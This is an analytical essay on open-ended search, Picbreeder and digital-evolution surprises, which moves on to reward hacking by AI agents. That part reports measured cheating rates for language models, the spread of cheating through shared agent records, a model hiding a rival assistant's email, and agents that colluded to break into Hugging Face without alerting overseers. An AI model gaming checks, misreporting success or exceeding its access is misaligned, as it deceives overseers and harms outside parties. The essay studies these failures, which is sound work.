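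They worry about what they call a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that a network handles one idea with several disconnected parts, for example by drawing the left and right halves of a face separately. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent interfere with one another, so that changing the hair in a picture also changes the trees behind it. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each idea appears once and can vary by itself. They compare the two to messy and well-organised programs that produce the same output.

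The experiment went as follows:

1. They took the network behind a Picbreeder image and rewrote it, without changing what it computes, as a standard layered network.
2. They gave a second network the same layout but random connection strengths, and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to draw the same image.
3. They drew a map of what each neuron in both networks does at every point of the image.
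4. They varied single connection strengths in both networks and watched how the image changed.

In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Changing one connection opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In a Picbreeder apple, changing one connection swings the stem around. In the copy of the skull, the maps are an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output, and changing a connection mostly smears the face.

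The contrast is striking, but it rests on three images (the skull, a butterfly and the apple) and largely on looking at the maps. Kumar and colleagues chose which connections to show, though they published the rest, and they checked that the disorder persists with ordinary activation functions and when they vary random combinations of connections. A bigger problem is that the networks differ in more than whether somebody set a target. The Picbreeder networks started tiny and grew, they evolved by mutation, and people chose among their offspring. People tend to breed from pictures whose offspring look good, which favours networks that still produce good pictures when mutated. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the role of NEAT is unclear. They suspect that the lack of a target matters more, but the evidence they cite, the larger networks in Woolley and Stanley's experiment, is poor.

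Kumar and colleagues' case that large language models have the same flaw is more speculative. In three trials of each problem, GPT-3 always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly and always got chickens, ducks and geese wrong. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but they say it may have unified its arithmetic or may only have covered the gaps. Either is possible, so correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires an agreed measure of a model's internal representations.

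They expected sceptics to reply that the problem disappears with enough data or never mattered. Published follow-ups have mostly asked what causes it:

- *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* accepts the hypothesis and restates it in causal terms. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes two networks that agree on everything observed but disagree once somebody intervenes.
- Gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to Picbreeder images after all, according to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity.
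- *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers, the networks behind language models, give independent parts of a problem separate directions in their internal space. If that holds widely, the skull is a poor guide to large models.

The most telling follow-up is *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote. Sheppard and colleagues train a second network to compress and rebuild the activity of the first. The first network has to do its task while keeping its activity easy to rebuild, so in effect it has two objectives. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this produced visibly more regular neurons. On a problem in modular arithmetic, a network trained this way needed about one-twelfth as many training steps to go from memorising examples to solving new ones, comparing medians over eight runs. Sheppard and colleagues say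 that open-ended search may not be necessary for good representations, which weakens the claim about requirements, at least where it relied on this evidence. However, they got the idea from looking at Picbreeder networks, which fits the claim about research fairly well.

### From pictures to science

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend the lesson to invention in general. Stanley had already applied it to evolution, technology and culture in a 2014 talk, *The Picbreeder Experiment*. They picture all possible inventions as one huge space, in which people can only reach places close to where somebody has already been. As in the deception argument, the steps seldom resemble the result, and the people who took them usually wanted something else. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for radio and telephones, and only later did anyone build computers out of them. A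 society that funds only work that visibly approaches a chosen goal will therefore not fund most of the steps. Stanley and Lehman would rather have people pursue what interests them and leave their results for others to build on, though they accept objectives for modest goals. The drawback of their approach is that nobody can predict which great things it will produce.

A sceptic can object that Picbreeder did have an objective, which was human taste. The site ranked pictures by their ratings and put the highest-rated on its front page, and ten users published more than half of the top-rated pictures. Woolley and Stanley reply that users had no common goal and that those who arrived with a specific goal often got frustrated. The ratings give them some support, because most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated, and breeding only from top-rated pictures would have lost them.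 Top-rated pictures did have about four times as many top-rated offspring as the average picture, but about four times as many users had branched them, so the extra attention may explain the difference.

The visitors' taste still mattered a great deal. Earle and colleagues replaced the visitors with AI models that can read images, and gave the models no target either. The human collection scored higher on most measures of variety and recognisability, and the models often published dozens of near-copies of one picture. Giving the models a thousand different personalities closed most of the gap, although 10–20% of the resulting pictures were noisy patterns. Choosing at random did worse on nearly every measure. Picbreeder is therefore evidence for search without a target, but its search was guided by people with varied tastes who could recognise things like faces in the pictures.

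Hindsight is harder to deal with. People tell the story of the car because it turned out well, and the published collection leaves out every attempt that a user abandoned. Kumar and colleagues say that most images on the site had ancestors that didn't resemble them, which is better evidence than an anecdote. But Secretan and colleagues show a chain of eight faces, each slightly more detailed than the one before, and remark that new designs are typically small modifications of old ones. Woolley and Stanley's reply, that the result is the whole stream of pictures, works for Picbreeder because anybody can browse the collection. Science has no comparable collection, and its curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere are mostly forgotten.

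The analogy between Picbreeder and scientific research is also imperfect in ways that favour Stanley and Lehman. A bad choice in a laboratory can waste years, rather than the single click it wastes on Picbreeder. Scientists can also often work out what something would do before building it, whereas NEAT changes networks without predicting the effects.

The United States announced in 1961 that it would put a person on the Moon and did so in 1969, which looks like planned greatness. Stanley and Lehman could reply that the goal was already close in 1961, because the main steps were in place and a Soviet cosmonaut had orbited the Earth. But Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had worked on rockets decades earlier with space travel in mind, so some of the early work did aim at the distant goal. Much of the money for large rockets, however, came from armies that wanted missiles, which is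 the kind of indirect route Stanley and Lehman would predict.

Their answer can explain away any counterexample. They can say that a planned project succeeded because its goal was close, or failed because its goal was too ambitious to plan for. Testing the claim properly would require classifying goals as near or distant before the work began, then comparing how planned and unplanned efforts fared.

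## The published collection of surprises from digital evolution

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered 32 stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, including that of the car Stanley bred on Picbreeder. They use "digital evolution" to mean evolution inside a computer, whether in an evolutionary algorithm or in an artificial-life world such as Tierra. Researchers had swapped such stories for decades, mostly at conferences and in laboratories, because journal articles have little room for results that got in the way of the experiment. Whether these surprises are evidence for searching without a target depends on how the stories were collected and what guided each search.

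### How Lehman and colleagues collected the stories

The organisers sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everybody behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the stories come from people who ran the experiments. Lehman and colleagues published a journal version in 2020. They sort the stories into four categories:

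- *Misspecified fitness functions*, where the search raised the score without doing what the researcher wanted.
- *Unintended debugging*, where it exploited a fault in software or hardware that the researcher didn't know about.
- *Exceeded expectations*, where it produced a legitimate solution that the researcher had not considered or had thought impossible.
- *Convergence with biology*, where something evolved that resembles a feature of living things, such as parasites or opposing muscles.

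### Loopholes and bugs

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored each one on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The early populations became tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep going. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before scoring started. Lehman and Stanley's walking robot also toppled forward to gain distance.

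Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump, but creatures could score well on both of the measures he used without jumping. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores were now nearly ten times as high, but they came from creatures built as a long pole with heavy blocks on top, which tipped over and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

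GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's "repair" always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Also testing whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out.

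Expert knowledge does not prevent the problem. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and scored each arrangement with the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms on the same point. The model allowed this, presumably because no physicist would have proposed it. After the physicists patched the model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

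In the debugging stories, the fault lies in the simulated world. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it higher the less stress it put on the plane and the pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a three-digit counter goes from 999 to 000. The simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. This category is hard to separate from the previous one, since the physicists' carbon model was both the simulated world and the score.

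### Unexpected solutions that worked

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici built small robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and evolved the strengths of the connections between them. The textbook way to make such a robot seek light is for each sensor to drive the opposite wheel, so that light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops, and some reversed into it. Spinning kept working at higher speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner, even though it looks inefficient. Watson and Ficici found that it evolved so readily because an extremely large share of the possible connection settings make a robot spin, while few produce the delicate balance that the textbook solution needs.

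In another story, digital organisms followed a trail of food. They could sense food and signals to turn, but not the end of the trail, so the researchers thought the best possible strategy was to take one step too many and accept a small penalty. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps.

The details that Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) gave in the original study, *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, make this less impressive. The counter evolved in one of 50 populations. The organisms met four trails, two with only right turns and two with only left turns, and this one was perfect only on the right-turn trails. It worked like this:

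1. A loop of 16 instructions moves the organism forward one step and adds 1 to a count that starts at 1.
2. The loop ends when the count reaches 128, which is after 127 steps.
3. The number 128 comes from the position of one of the loop's instructions in the organism's own genome. A late mutation inserted an instruction further up and pushed it there.

The designers had unintentionally given both right-turn trails 127 steps after the third turn. When Grabowski and colleagues lengthened one of them, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar right-turn trail, it never left the loop, and failed to reproduce.

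So the organism had exploited an accidental pattern. In another case, networks that should have learned which foods were poisonous just alternated between eating and refusing, because food and poison always came in alternation. Lehman and colleagues classify that case as a misspecified fitness function and the step counter as a valid solution. Both behaviours depended on a quirk of the test, so the classification seems to depend mainly on whether the researchers liked the result.

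### Lenski's experiment on complex functions

One story in the biology category comes from a controlled experiment and is more informative about objectives than the rest of the collection. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied how evolution produces something complex, using Avida, a world of self-copying programs that compete for the energy to run their own instructions. Their example was EQU, a function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. For the shorter strings 1100 and 1010, the output would be 1001.

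The ancestor could only copy itself. An organism that performed any of nine logic functions received energy faster, by a factor that grew with the function's difficulty. NAND, one of the simplest, doubled the rate, while AND multiplied it by 4 and EQU by 32. An organism that performed several functions had its rate multiplied by each factor. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward.

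| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but EQU never appeared when simpler functions earned no reward. Too little searching does not explain this, since the populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genomes on average than those rewarded for all nine functions.

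In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced the complete ancestry of the eventual winner. EQU appeared at the 111th step at which an offspring differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 did not change it and 18 lowered it. The 110th step destroyed NAND, which cut fitness by more than half. The 111th produced EQU, which multiplied the energy supply by 32 under the reward table, and destroyed AND, which divided it by 4, so the supply rose 8-fold overall. To test whether the harmful mutation had contributed to EQU or had merely been carried along, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU. The organism lost EQU, which showed that the mutation had been a stepping stone to it.

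In five of the 23 successful populations, a harmful mutation occurred immediately before EQU appeared, and in three of these EQU depended on it. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) later reported that populations in which researchers disallowed harmful mutations reached lower fitness than unrestricted ones, which suggests that such mutations matter for more than one function.

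These results support one part of the deception argument, that rewarding only an ambitious goal can fail completely, but they don't support dropping objectives. The EQU-only populations had nothing to follow, because no organism earned anything until it had the whole function, whereas the robots in the hard maze were misled. A longer list of rewards helped, but the researchers had fixed that list in advance and graded it by difficulty. The necessary harmful mutations also persisted under those fixed rewards, since selection in Avida doesn't remove every weaker organism before it can reproduce. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had unfairly favored success by rewarding useful components. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, which is a good answer about biology. Testing the claim about methods would also require a comparison with a search for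 novelty, which the experiment lacks.

### What a list of surprises can prove

The collection establishes that evolving programs can surprise the people who write them, since one well-documented case is enough to prove that. It also shows that the same kinds of surprise recur in different laboratories. Years after Sims's work, Nick Cheney and colleagues built a simulator for soft robots that took coarser time steps when a body had fewer cells. Bodies evolved to have only a few cells, sank into the ground between time steps, and drifted along on the force with which the simulator pushed them back out. Well before the call for stories, in the 2003 profile *Digital Evolution*, Christoph Adami recalled running early versions of Avida overnight and finding "weird things" in the morning that came from bugs.

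Like the later collection by Dharna and colleagues, this one can't show how often surprises happen, because nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. The 90 submissions could have come from 900 experiments, a rate of one in ten, or from 90,000, a rate of one in a thousand. The organisers also kept only about a third of the submissions. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". That may be true, but a list of selected examples is the wrong evidence for it. Their better argument is that researchers conventionally publish only the final, successful experiment, which leaves many surprises out of the literature. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many are left out.

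"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" acknowledges that it offers no formal proof. It defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, which is subjective, so only the experimenter can report it. It also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning of it, and asks readers not to dismiss a result because it looks obvious afterwards. That is fair, but the researchers telling the stories may also misremember what they expected. Few of the accounts mention a prediction written down beforehand, and some of the stories were more than twenty years old.

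"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" proposes a future survey of how often researchers experience surprise, perhaps with physiological measurements to check their answers. The survey would measure how common surprises are, which the collection does not, but it would still rely mostly on self-reports. It would probably be better for researchers to record their predictions before each run and for outsiders to compare them with the results.

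### How many of the surprises had a fixed objective

Lehman and colleagues don't number their 32 stories, which they print under 27 headings. The table sorts the headings by what guided the search.

| Category | One fixed score | Set rewards in Avida | Best of each of many kinds | No score | Not clear from the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
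| Unintended debugging | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exceeded expectations | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Convergence with biology | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The first column includes designs scored on several fixed criteria. Avida has its own column because its organisms compete to reproduce, as in nature, but researchers choose which tasks earn a bonus, as *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains. The third column holds quality diversity and related methods, including the search that found a way for a six-legged robot to walk on its elbows. One heading in that column also covers a second story, which had a single fixed score. Only the Picbreeder car and Tierra, the artificial world in which parasites evolved, clearly had no score.

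More than half of the headings therefore describe a search that optimized a measure chosen in advance, and the count rises to 18 of 27 if the Avida rewards are included. Counting individual stories would probably raise the share, because nearly all the headings with several stories are in the first column. So a surprising result doesn't indicate that the search lacked an objective, and a list of surprises is no reason to drop objectives or to prefer them. Fitness functions are the usual choice in engineering applications of evolution, so most of the experiments behind the submissions may have used one.

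A defender of open-ended search could reply that the quality of the surprises matters more than their number. Eight of the 15 headings with a fixed score are about loopholes or bugs, compared with only one of the five grouped as having no single score or set task. That one is a borderline case, in which a robot arm with a disabled gripper learned to hit a box in a way that forced its fingers open around the box. But this pattern is partly true by definition, because nobody can misspecify a score that doesn't exist. The researchers' usual remedy also counts against this reply. Sims, the users of GenProg and several others kept the objective, corrected the score or the simulator, and then got results they wanted.

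The collection's best evidence against fixed objectives comes from populations that could evolve their own mutation rates. Researchers expected this to help, but the rates fell to zero because most mutations are harmful in the short run. Without mutations, the populations stopped adapting. Lehman and colleagues report that the problem goes away when selection isn't focused on short-term improvement.

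A few of the stories bear on the claim about research. Carole Knibbe was studying the order of genes in simulated genomes for her doctorate and had no significant results. She met the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor and told him that her only clear finding was trivial, since it showed just that genome size varied with the mutation rate, in both the coding and the non-coding parts. Duret recognised that the finding about the non-coding parts was new, and it led to a new mathematical model of genome evolution. This unplanned result became a stepping stone, but it came out of a planned project and needed an expert to notice it. The collection would not include similar accidents that no expert noticed.

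### Creativity or oversight

Lehman and colleagues call something creative if it is original and effective, and they conclude that evolution is "inherently creative". A sceptic can say instead that the solutions were already in the space of possible solutions the researcher had defined, and that the researcher had overlooked them.

This dispute is older than digital evolution. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, "has no pretension to originate anything". Alan Turing replied in 1950 as if she had said that a machine could never surprise him, an interpretation that *What got lost in translation* calls peculiar. The collection similarly uses evidence of surprise to draw a conclusion about creativity. Lehman and colleagues point out that many programs have outcomes nobody can predict without running them. That explains how a program can surprise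 its own author, but unpredictability isn't enough to show creativity, since a source of random numbers is also unpredictable.

The spinning robots fit the sceptical account well, because so many settings make a robot spin that a batch of random ones would probably have revealed the behaviour without any evolution. EQU is harder to explain this way. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length, and the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU went through roughly a billion genomes between them without finding it. Where EQU did evolve, the search had built something that blind sampling was very unlikely to find. But in this clearest case of construction, Lenski and colleagues already knew an answer, since they had named EQU, rewarded it and written a 19-instruction program for it themselves.

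To decide between the readings in a particular case, it would help to measure how often random candidates solve the problem and whether experts, asked beforehand and given time to think, propose the solution. If random sampling finds it quickly, or the experts list it, the researcher had probably just overlooked it. "Creative" seems a reasonable word if neither happens and the solution also works outside the conditions it evolved in, which the step counter would not.

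Peter Bentley's tables come closest to having a prediction on record. In the 1990s professional designers told him that evolution could not invent even something as simple as a table. He scored candidate designs on having a flat top, standing up under a load and being light enough to carry, and several different working tables evolved. Somebody built one, and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. The designers were wrong about the method, and the table is good evidence for the claim about usefulness. It is weaker evidence of originality, since one of the evolved designs was the classic four-legged table.

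## Lists of agents that exploited their rewards

Many of the digital-evolution stories concern programs that raised their score without doing what the researcher wanted, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of examples in 2018. Most of them involve a program pursuing a fixed objective, which makes the list look like evidence against using objectives.

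### What the list includes

Krakovna introduced the list in a post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which merged several shorter lists and invited readers to submit more examples. To qualify, a solution must literally satisfy the stated objective without solving the problem the designer had in mind, and it must clearly be a hack, not just a poor solution. Krakovna checks submissions against these criteria and excludes results that are merely surprising.

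The list started with 30 examples. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put it at around 60 in *Specification gaming*. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list made by April 2024, has 62, so growth seems to have nearly stopped. At least 14 of the 62 come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, so the two lists are not independent evidence. Only one entry is about a model that writes text.

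The list is used mainly by people who work on AI safety, to show newcomers that such failures really happen. Writers on the forum LessWrong were still linking to it in July 2026. Krakovna argues for a long list because people shown one example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole. That reply is harder to make about fifty examples, each of which looks obvious only afterwards.

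### The boat race

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained to raise this score, on the assumption that the score would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

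Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that each target is worth 100 points and that one circle takes 7.5 seconds.

| Behaviour | Targets hit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the course in two minutes | 40 | 4,000 |
| Circle for two minutes | 48 | 4,800 |
| Circle for two and a half minutes | 60 | 6,000 |

A 1,000-point bonus for finishing would make the race worth 5,000, more than two minutes of circling earns, but circling would earn more again if the game allowed another half-minute. A sounder repair is to reward progress along the course and deduct the same amount for going backwards. If Φ is the distance covered along the course, each step earns Φ(new position) − Φ(old position), so a full circle earns zero. Such rewards are called potential-based, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that other intermediate rewards can change which behaviour is best.

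Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward matching the true aim is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and that agents find it hard to learn from. Designers therefore substitute a reward that gives more frequent feedback, usually by trial and error. Lenski's populations had the same difficulty when only EQU was rewarded with energy. Rewards for intermediate steps can guide a search that might otherwise have nothing to follow, but the search may keep collecting those rewards and go no further.

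A theoretical result suggests that designers can't avoid this risk entirely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) compares a true measure of success with a proxy, the measure that the agent is actually trained on. The proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour, from π to π′, raises the average proxy score and lowers the average true score:

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π), but J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

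If the agent may mix its actions at random in any proportions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true measure does or one of the two measures is constant. Roughly, if the two measures ever disagree, some small shift in the mixture raises one and lowers the other. Although this harmful shift exists, a particular search may never find it. Proxies that can't be hacked do exist when the agent can choose from only a limited set of behaviours.

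### Ingenuity or a bad specification

In the main example given by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead. They describe this as a good sign for somebody developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to raise its score, but as a failure for somebody who wants the blocks stacked, caused by a flaw in the reward.

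Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts and helped AlphaGo win the game. They place both on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and say they have no objective way to distinguish the two.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. This needs some care, since nobody intended Move 37 either. What has to be intended is the result, not the method. With that change, the definition leads to a usable test:

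1. Before the run, write down the result wanted and any rules that a solution must respect, separately from the score.
2. Check whether the solution delivers that result, using a measure that played no part in the search.
3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the positions of the targets or the particular test inputs, and check again.
4. Call a high-scoring solution gamed if it fails either check or breaks a rule, and valid if it passes, however odd it looks.

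Move 37 passes because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. The boat fails at step 2. The digital organism that counted its steps along the trail fails at step 3 because it relied on the trail's exact length.

Eurisko is harder to classify. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program won a tournament for designing fleets of warships two years in a row, partly by buying a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. Krakovna's list includes this as an exploited loophole. But Lenat presumably wanted to win, and by that standard the fleets were valid, though the organisers may have wanted a contest between plausible navies. The test requires someone to state an intention before the surprising result, but it doesn't settle whose intention counts.

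An agent can fail such a test even when its reward is correct. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward and pursue it competently in new situations, in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. They treat this as a separate problem that a better reward would not necessarily fix.

### From anecdotes to measured rates

Like the digital-evolution stories, Krakovna's list can't show how often gaming happens. Language models made this easier to study, because researchers can run one model on the same task hundreds of times and count how often it games the task. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) describes an early test in which models were told to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often hacked the test without being prompted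 to do so. Older models did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model sorts a user's email, which includes a message recommending a better email assistant. In the control version, the message recommends a better assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. If the model hides the first message more often than the second, the difference counts as gaming. The comparison doesn't require guessing the model's intentions, because only the incentive changes.

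Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its reward at least some of the time in most of the settings, with Grok 4 doing so most and two Claude models least. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward as a model practises tasks. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, so a model that gamed its reward 10 times in 100 before this training would do so 13 to 27 times afterwards. Some of the rise may reflect ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, found reward hacking harder to produce by reinforcement learning than its researchers had expected. This is possibly because the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily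 carry reward hacking over from one problem to another.

Outside evaluators and AI companies have reported much higher rates of reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects these rates for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

| Measured by | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, an independent evaluator, 2025 | Attempts at a coding task that involved reward hacking | 80% |
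| METR, early 2026 | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to reward hack on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | about 80% |
| Cursor, a coding company, June 2026 | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| Transluce, a research group, August 2026 | Real coding sessions with severe cheating, such as lying about success | nearly 2% |

These figures measure different things. Evaluators tend to pick hard tasks with an exploitable weakness, so a rate of 80% describes what a model does when cheating is possible and honest work is difficult. The 2% comes from ordinary use and counts only severe cases. Anthropic's own investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, found two successful and sixteen failed attempts to recover the answer key, which is a count of incidents rather than a rate.

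Nothing METR tried in its 2025 experiment brought the model's cheating rate below 70%. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and the rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended. All the reported figures are multiples of five, which suggests few runs per prompt, so the increase may be due to chance.

Krakovna and colleagues predicted that better algorithms would find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Rogero reports that exploits have become more sophisticated, but the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often is mixed. Cursor found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The test suite ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Claude models. On another suite, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

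### How cheating spreads through a shared record

Open-ended systems usually keep an archive so that later candidates can build on earlier ones. Teams of AI agents often share a record of their work for the same reason. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when that record contains a cheat. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. About four-fifths of the agents used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

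Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not tailor code to the tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised that test's input. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models checked them without information about the experimental condition.

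| Agents compared | Cheated in the first group | Cheated in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat / saw only honest work | 94% | 4% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after an accepted cheat / after an empty record | 70% | 32% |
| New problem for a fresh agent with the first agent's notes, after an accepted cheat / after an empty record | 39% | 32% |
| Networks of 256: had a cheating neighbour / had none | 44% | 2% |
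| After a warning from an honest agent: cheat labelled accepted / unlabelled | 82% | 20% |

The first row probably overstates the effect of exposure, because working teams filled their own records and cheats would turn up more often on problems that were easy to cheat on. The effect was still very large in a cleaner experiment with planted cheats. With no accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 44% of the time, gpt-5.6-terra 17% and gpt-4.1 9%. With one in view, the rates were 96%, 58% and 86%.

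The 44% starting rate is also much higher than the 7% of agents who cheated when working alone in the first experiment. Teams cheated 33% of the time in their first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and weren't given the sentence. The first cheats therefore seem to have come more from telling agents what the evaluator checks than from teamwork.

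Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and that any visible cheat may show them a method that works. The second explanation would account for why agents copied rejected cheats. If it is right, deleting those cheats from the record might reduce copying, but Vaid did not test this.

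Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted the first cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library where every accepted proof was stored automatically. After one agent found a weakness in the checker, others came across its false proofs while looking for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

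In July 2026 such behaviour harmed an outside company when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for six days for the inquiry they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents cooperated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Agents often recognised that the attack was unrelated to their assignment, but none alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

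Vaid's results may not explain the incident. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have brought together agents willing to cheat more than it changed honest ones. Vaid's experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw the planted records of a cheat.

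### Whether gaming counts against objectives

The lists and the measured rates are good evidence that specification is hard. Competent people in many laboratories wrote scoring rules with gaps they hadn't noticed, and explicit instructions not to cheat often didn't stop agents from exploiting them. This matters for the claim about usefulness, because anyone who wants to use an unexpected solution needs an evaluator that the search can't easily exploit.

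The lists provide much less evidence for or against the claim about methods. Krakovna's list includes only behaviour that satisfies a stated objective, so a search without one can't appear on it, however useless its results. Objective-based searches that worked as intended don't appear either, so the list can't be used to compare the two approaches.

Gaming is also a different problem from deception, which keeps a search from reaching a high score. The boat already scored higher than a human. A better search would only have found the lagoon sooner, and the remedy was a better way of scoring. One entry on the list comes from Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games that require a lot of exploration. It found a bug in *Montezuma's Revenge* that let it collect unlimited points in one room.

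Open-ended search can satisfy its measure of novelty in ways nobody wanted, although a defender could argue that it has no objective to game. When a maze was missing walls, for example, novelty search sent robots wandering outside it.

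## Unexpected designs in engineering

Engineers can't rely on an unexpected design until they know that it will keep working outside the test used to select it. Peter Bentley's evolved table passed this check by staying in use for nearly two decades, but tables are unusually easy to judge. Automated search has also produced odd-looking designs for circuits, antennas, walking robots, radio chips and gravitational-wave detectors, which are harder to judge. One of these designs has flown in space.

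### A circuit tied to its surroundings

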